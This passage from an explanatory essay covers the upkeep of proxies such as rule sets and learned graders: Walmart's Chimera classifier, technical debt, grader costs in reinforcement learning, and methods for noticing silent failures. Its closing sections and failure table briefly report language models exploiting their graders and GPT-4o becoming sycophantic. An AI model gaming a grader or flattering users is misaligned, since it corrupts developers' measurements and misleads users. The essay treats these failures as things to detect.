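A better-organized group can manipulate the viewpoints that the system infers for its accounts. Some accounts could first rate notes like one side and others like the opposite side, and then all of them could support the same note. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) demonstrates an attack in which a coordinated group fabricates this kind of diverse agreement, and estimates how much effort it takes. The attack relies on a basic property of matrix factorization rather than a software bug. X's full system has other components to counter abuse and coordinated rating, so an attack that succeeds against the core formula may not work on the live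 site.

Suppressing notes may be easier than promoting them. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) simulated raters who marked good notes as unhelpful only if the notes had a particular slant. When these raters made up about 20% of the total, they suppressed all the helpful notes they targeted without affecting other notes. On a platform the size of X, 20% of all raters is a very large group. Raters who marked down good notes of every kind disrupted the system at a lower percentage.

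Suppression that targets notes with a particular slant is easier to detect than indiscriminate bad rating, because fewer notes with that slant are published. Someone may have to check the quality of the published notes independently to discover indiscriminate bad rating.

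## The cost of upkeep and how failures are noticed

Every time spammers find a way past a filter, someone has to repair it. Proxies also go out of date even when nobody is attacking them. Shops stock new products, slang changes, and a language model in training starts writing answers unlike those its developers used to test the grader.

### Writing, checking and retiring rules

Companies publish little about how they maintain their rules, but *Why Big Data Industrial Systems Need Rules* (Suganthan G.C., Sun and colleagues, 2015) describes Walmart's product classifier, Chimera, in detail. Chimera sorts millions of products into more than 5,000 types, such as "rings" and "area rugs". Walmart requires at least 92% of its classifications to be correct, because customers have trouble finding misclassified products on the website.

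In March 2014 Chimera had 20,459 rules. One of them assigns the type "rings" to any product with "ring" or "rings" in its title. An analyst can write 30 to 50 simple rules a day, and at that rate would need 409 to 682 working days to write the whole set. Harder rules take longer. For motor oil, the analyst had to find all the words that can replace "motor" in a title, such as "engine", "truck" and "scooter". This often took hours, until Walmart built a tool that suggests candidates and cut the average to four minutes.

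Rules need upkeep after they are written. The rule for rings would also match a ring binder, so someone has to add an exception. If Walmart splits the type "pants" into "work pants" and "jeans", the rules for "pants" no longer apply and someone has to retire them. Two analysts may write overlapping rules without knowing it, such as one for "denim jeans" and one for "jeans".

The number of pairs that could overlap or conflict grows much faster than the number of rules:

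pairs = n(n − 1)/2

A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, and a set of 200 contains 19,900. Chimera's rules form about 209 million pairs. Most pairs never matter, since few titles match both a rug rule and a ring rule. A program can also search for overlaps. But if each new rule overlaps with one in 1,000 of the existing ones, the 100th rule will probably cause no conflicts, while the 20,000th will cause about 20.

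Merging rules reduces their number but can make repairs harder. When a merged rule misclassifies a product, the analyst first has to work out which part of the rule caused the error.

Checking each rule's accuracy also takes a lot of work. If people judged 50 products per rule, Chimera would need over a million judgments. Some rules, such as one that classifies Christmas trees as holiday decorations, match so few products that a general sample may contain none of those products. Checking a sample of everything the rules classify takes less work, but people can't tell from it which rules are bad.

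Old code can be dangerous if nobody removes it. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues) cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Engineers often add such experiments as branches in a program that can each be on or off. Ten branches give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give more than a million, so nobody can test them all.

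### Why one change can alter a whole learned system

A learned proxy needs labels, retraining, monitoring and computing power. Chimera's learned classifiers had 852,000 labeled products to train on, but still had too few examples for about 30% of product types.

Sculley and colleagues at Google argued in 2015 that machine learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to develop but difficult and expensive to maintain. They summed up one reason as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Fitting sets all of a model's weights together, so a change in one input can change the weight on every other input.

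Suppose an operator predicts how users would rate a post from two measurements that usually rise and fall together, both on the same scale:

score = 0.5 × reading time + 0.5 × scrolling distance

An app update then stops recording scrolling, so half of every score disappears. Retraining fixes this by raising the weight on reading time to about 1, but errors in reading time now count twice as much. If people had set the weights by hand, losing the scrolling data would still have changed the scores, but the weight on reading time would have stayed at 0.5 until someone edited it. In a neural network, retraining can change millions of numbers at once.

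Retraining can also disrupt hand-built parts of the same system. Suppose a forum removes comments that score above 0.8, and a retrained classifier gives a typical insult 0.75 instead of 0.85. The insult now stays up, even if the classifier is as good as ever at telling insults from other comments. Sculley and colleagues suggest setting such thresholds automatically on fresh labeled data after each update. Correcting an input can also do harm, because a model that has learned to compensate for a faulty measurement will go on compensating after someone fixes the measurement.

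Sculley and colleagues drew these lessons from experience and did not measure what the problems cost. They note that there is no strict metric for "technical debt", their term for maintenance work that teams put off.

How often a model needs retraining depends on how fast its data changes. Zinkevich writes in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to Google's practices, that most advertising systems need daily updates because new ads arrive every day. If the search model for Google Play, the company's app store, is not updated, it can do harm in under a month.

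Learned systems are also more prone to what Zinkevich calls silent failures. If one input stops updating, the model adjusts and its results get worse only gradually. Google Play once used a table that had been out of date for six months. Refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%.

### When to start with rules and when to replace them

Zinkevich advises teams without much data to start with a simple heuristic, or rule of thumb, such as ranking apps by how often people install them. Zinkevich's rough guess is that a heuristic gets a product halfway to the improvement that machine learning would bring. Once a team has data and a clear goal, the advice is to switch to a learned model instead of making the heuristic more complex, because Zinkevich considers a complex heuristic "unmaintainable" and a learned model easier to update.

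The old rules can still be useful after the switch. A spam filter can keep blocking blacklisted senders without having to learn what the blacklist means. A team can also use the heuristic's score, or the measurements behind it, as inputs to the model.

Walmart went in the opposite direction. Its Chimera system began with learned classifiers alone and fell short of 92% precision. After Walmart added rules, precision stayed between 92% and 93% over more than 16 million products.

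Some rules, such as that a product with an ISBN is a book, were easier to write than to learn. Others covered product types with too little training data. Rules also suited Walmart's staff. A system like Chimera typically had one or two developers, who often moved to other projects once it was stable, and two or three analysts who couldn't program. When the learned classifiers made a mistake, the analysts could immediately write a rule to correct it, while the developers might need several rounds of trial and error to find and fix the cause. Analysts could also switch off a bad rule with little effect on the rest of the system. For legal reasons, Walmart might have to explain why Chimera had put some products, such as medicines, in a category.

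The two accounts conflict less than they seem. Zinkevich warns against a complicated heuristic, whose parts can be hard to change separately, while Chimera's rules are mostly short statements that an analyst can remove one at a time. Zinkevich also writes for engineers who can retrain a model. Both accounts describe their companies' own practices, and neither reports a trial in which similar teams maintained the two kinds of system. Chimera's classifiers were also much less capable than today's language models, which can apply a written policy without training examples.

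Walmart later generated about 100,000 additional readable rules automatically from labeled products. These rules had an estimated precision of 92% to 95% and cut the number of products that Chimera declined to classify by 18%. Readable rules therefore don't all have to be written by hand, though analysts still reviewed the less certain generated rules when they had time.

### Measured costs of programs and model graders

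Most of the prices given in recent work on language models are for running a grader during training. OpenAI charges customers $100 per hour to train its o4-mini model by reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API*, customers who grade answers with a program pay only for the training time it uses, while those who use an OpenAI model as the grader also pay for its tokens. A grader that reasons before giving a grade may take ten times as long as one that doesn't.

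*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) compares programs with learned rewards on time and quality. BLEU is a formula that measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. The last reward in the table checks for keywords from reference answers and runs short programs that test the answer's style. A language model chose the keywords and wrote the programs before training, at an estimated cost of $21.36 for 10,000 questions.

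| Reward | Extra time per training step | Llama 3.1 8B's average on five open-ended tests |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | | 40.9 |
| BLEU | 0.67% | 39.4 |
| Reward model | 8.28% | 44.3 |
| Keywords and style programs | 0.71% | 46.3 |

Both program-based rewards added very little time, but training on BLEU made the model slightly worse. The keyword method did better than the reward model, though the method's developers ran the comparison and a language model graded most of the tests.

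Graders can slow training much more when they run on another company's servers. In *Silence the Judge* (2026), calls to GPT-4o took 58% to 63% of total training time, because the service accepted only two requests per second and each request took one to two minutes. Rule-based checks avoided this delay.

Programs aren't always faster than model graders. In *JURY-RL* (2026), formal proof checking in Lean added about 200 seconds to each training step, compared with 80 seconds for a model grader. The Lean system also uses a language model, so this doesn't compare a program alone with a model.

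The choice of model can affect cost more than the choice between a program and a model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) reports that grading 1,000 medical answers against rubrics cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, and $0.45 and $0.08 with the open models Gemma 4 26B and GPT-oss 20B, respectively. At those prices, grading 96,000 answers would cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma.

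Models trained with Gemma scored, on average, only 1 point below those trained with the best grader for each test. The researchers picked Gemma after seeing these results, and they never trained a model with Claude as the grader because it would have cost too much. They also used rubrics to score the trained models, so they could have missed faults that the rubrics left out. One weak grader left the smallest model worse than before training, so the results don't show that any cheap grader is good enough.

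Cheap graders may also be less reliable on difficult cases. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well models judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Claude Opus 4.8, which cost about $100 for one pass through the full test set, was right on 69.7% of the hard cases, while the best judge costing under $3 was right on 57.0%. At Claude's price, a training run with millions of judgments would be too expensive.

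Using small graders trained for one job can reduce the compute needed. In *DecomposeRL* (2026), training a model to check factual claims took 240 GPU-hours with a large grader and 48 with a set of small ones, and the model's average score fell only from 86.3 to 85.8. Training the small graders took another 24 hours. Ten runs would take 2,400 GPU-hours with the large grader. With the small ones, they would take 504 if the developers trained the graders once, or 720 if they retrained them before every run.

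Repairs can be cheap once someone has found the fault. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated method that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

None of these works measures the whole cost of upkeep, and nobody appears to have compared that cost between hand-built and learned proxies of equal quality.

### Which mistakes draw complaints

People complain about a mistake if it harms them and they can see it. The author of a removed comment may object, but someone whose spam filter blocks a message they wanted may never know that it arrived. At Walmart, products that Chimera declined to classify went to a team that tried to classify them by hand, so people saw those cases, but a product that Chimera misclassified could go straight to the website.

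In training, usually nobody is there to complain about a checker's mistakes, and wrong acceptances can look like success. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are correct. If the checker wrongly rejects 100 correct answers, the measured success rate is 20%, which may disappoint the developers enough to make them investigate. They may be pleased if it instead wrongly accepts 100 incorrect answers, because the measured rate is then 40%.

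Even wrong rejections can go unnoticed if developers assume the model is weak. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of 226,000 answers that checkers had rejected, 38.5% of which were correct. They also cite a grader that went from catching 68% of wrong answers to catching 17% as the models it judged improved.

### Looking for failures that nobody reports

A second measure can reveal that a proxy has stopped tracking its target. Huang and colleagues discovered that a model was exploiting its grader because they also had GPT-4o regularly grade the model's answers to 1,000 training questions. The second measure has to be independent of the first. Before releasing the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tested the model partly with the same kind of user ratings it had added to training.

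Sculley and colleagues recommend some measures that take little effort for systems in use. One is to keep comparing predicted rates, such as the share of posts that will get a reply, with the actual rates, though a model that predicted the average for every post would pass this test. Another is to limit how often the system can take an action, and to set off an alarm when it reaches the limit. If a filter that normally blocks 20% of messages suddenly blocks 40%, the alarm can alert an engineer before users complain.

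Operators can also keep a small group on the old system, or on no system at all. Zinkevich recommends letting 1% of traffic through a spam filter unchecked. If the filter normally blocks 75% of spam, it will still block at least 74%, and the operator learns how users react to messages it would have blocked. About 10,000 such messages are enough for a good estimate of how often the filter is wrong. If it is wrong on 1% of them, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points.

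Keeping some users on the old system for months can reveal effects that a short test misses. Zinkevich describes a ranking that scores each app only on its own past clicks. At first it performs like the old ranking, but it never shows new apps. Comparing the two groups can still miss changes that reach both. When European parties wrote more negative posts to suit Facebook's new ranking, users still on the old ranking would have seen those posts too.

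User surveys can measure the target more directly. Milli and colleagues asked users about individual tweets and found that they did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking selected. Click counts could not have shown this. But people can't report a convincing falsehood they believed or a useful post they never saw. A survey of 1,000 people also has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it would easily miss a fault that affects 1% of users.

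**Random human review** can find mistakes that nobody has complained about. Walmart had crowdworkers judge a sample of Chimera's results, and analysts examined the ones marked wrong. If precision was too low, the team added rules and training data and ran the products through Chimera again. Estimating precision this way takes a fairly large sample. With 300 products and a precision near 92%, the margin of error is about 3 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 2,800 products. Reviewers can also all miss the same mistake, as when OpenAI's evaluators couldn't tell that a robot hand wasn't grasping an object.

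A second measure and random review are the most useful ways to catch wrong acceptances because they don't depend on a user noticing the mistake. A second measure usually takes fewer resources to run continuously than random review, but people still have to check that it tracks the target.

### Facebook's demotion fault

Facebook demotes some posts, such as those from accounts that repeatedly share misinformation, instead of deleting them. In October 2021 its engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the feed. According to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022), which draws on an internal report, these accounts were getting up to 30% more views instead of fewer.

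The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks and then returned several times, until they fixed the bug on March 11, 2022. During that time the feed also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect before October 2021.

The company disputes how serious the fault was. The internal report called it a "massive ranking failure" that exposed up to half of all feed views to potential risks, though this doesn't mean that half the posts people saw were harmful. The Jakarta Post (2022) quotes Joe Osborne, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company Meta, as saying The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug. Osborne told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies five times, along with small, temporary increases in its internal metrics.

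Demotion has a simple purpose, but knowing it didn't help engineers find out why the running system was doing the opposite. They noticed the fault through its effect on the feed. Comparing the views of posts marked for demotion with those of similar unmarked posts every day would have shown sooner that demotion was failing, though not why.

### How long documented failures lasted

The failures in the table are not a fair sample. Researchers were looking for the failures they found in experiments, companies often discovered theirs by accident, and failures that nobody has noticed are missing. Some faults also do little damage. In the experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, for example, training against a check that lacked one policy rule did no measurable harm.

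| Failure | Kind of proxy | Duration | What revealed it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google ranked a Holocaust denier's page first | Mostly hand-built signals | Unknown | Reports from outside Google | Changed the ranking |
| Facebook gave angry reactions extra weight | Hand-set weight on a learned prediction | About three years | Employees' warnings, data analysis and research on users | Set the weight to zero |
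| Facebook failed to demote harmful posts | Demotion step in a partly learned ranking | About five months after engineers noticed it; the bug was over two years old | A surge of misinformation | Fixed a software bug |
| Google Play used an outdated table | Input to a learned model | Six months | Unknown | Refreshed the table |
| GPT-4o became sycophantic | Learned reward signals with set weights | About five days | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring | Restored the old version, which took about a day |
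| A math checker accepted some answers that were off by one | Program | Unknown | An outside audit | Needs one edit |
| A math grader accepted single symbols and meaningless text | Fine-tuned language model | From about step 450 to the end of training | GPT-4o's grades | A different type of grader avoided the problem |
| Medical rubrics rewarded long, less accurate answers | Written criteria applied by a model | One training run | Ratings made without the rubrics | None tested |
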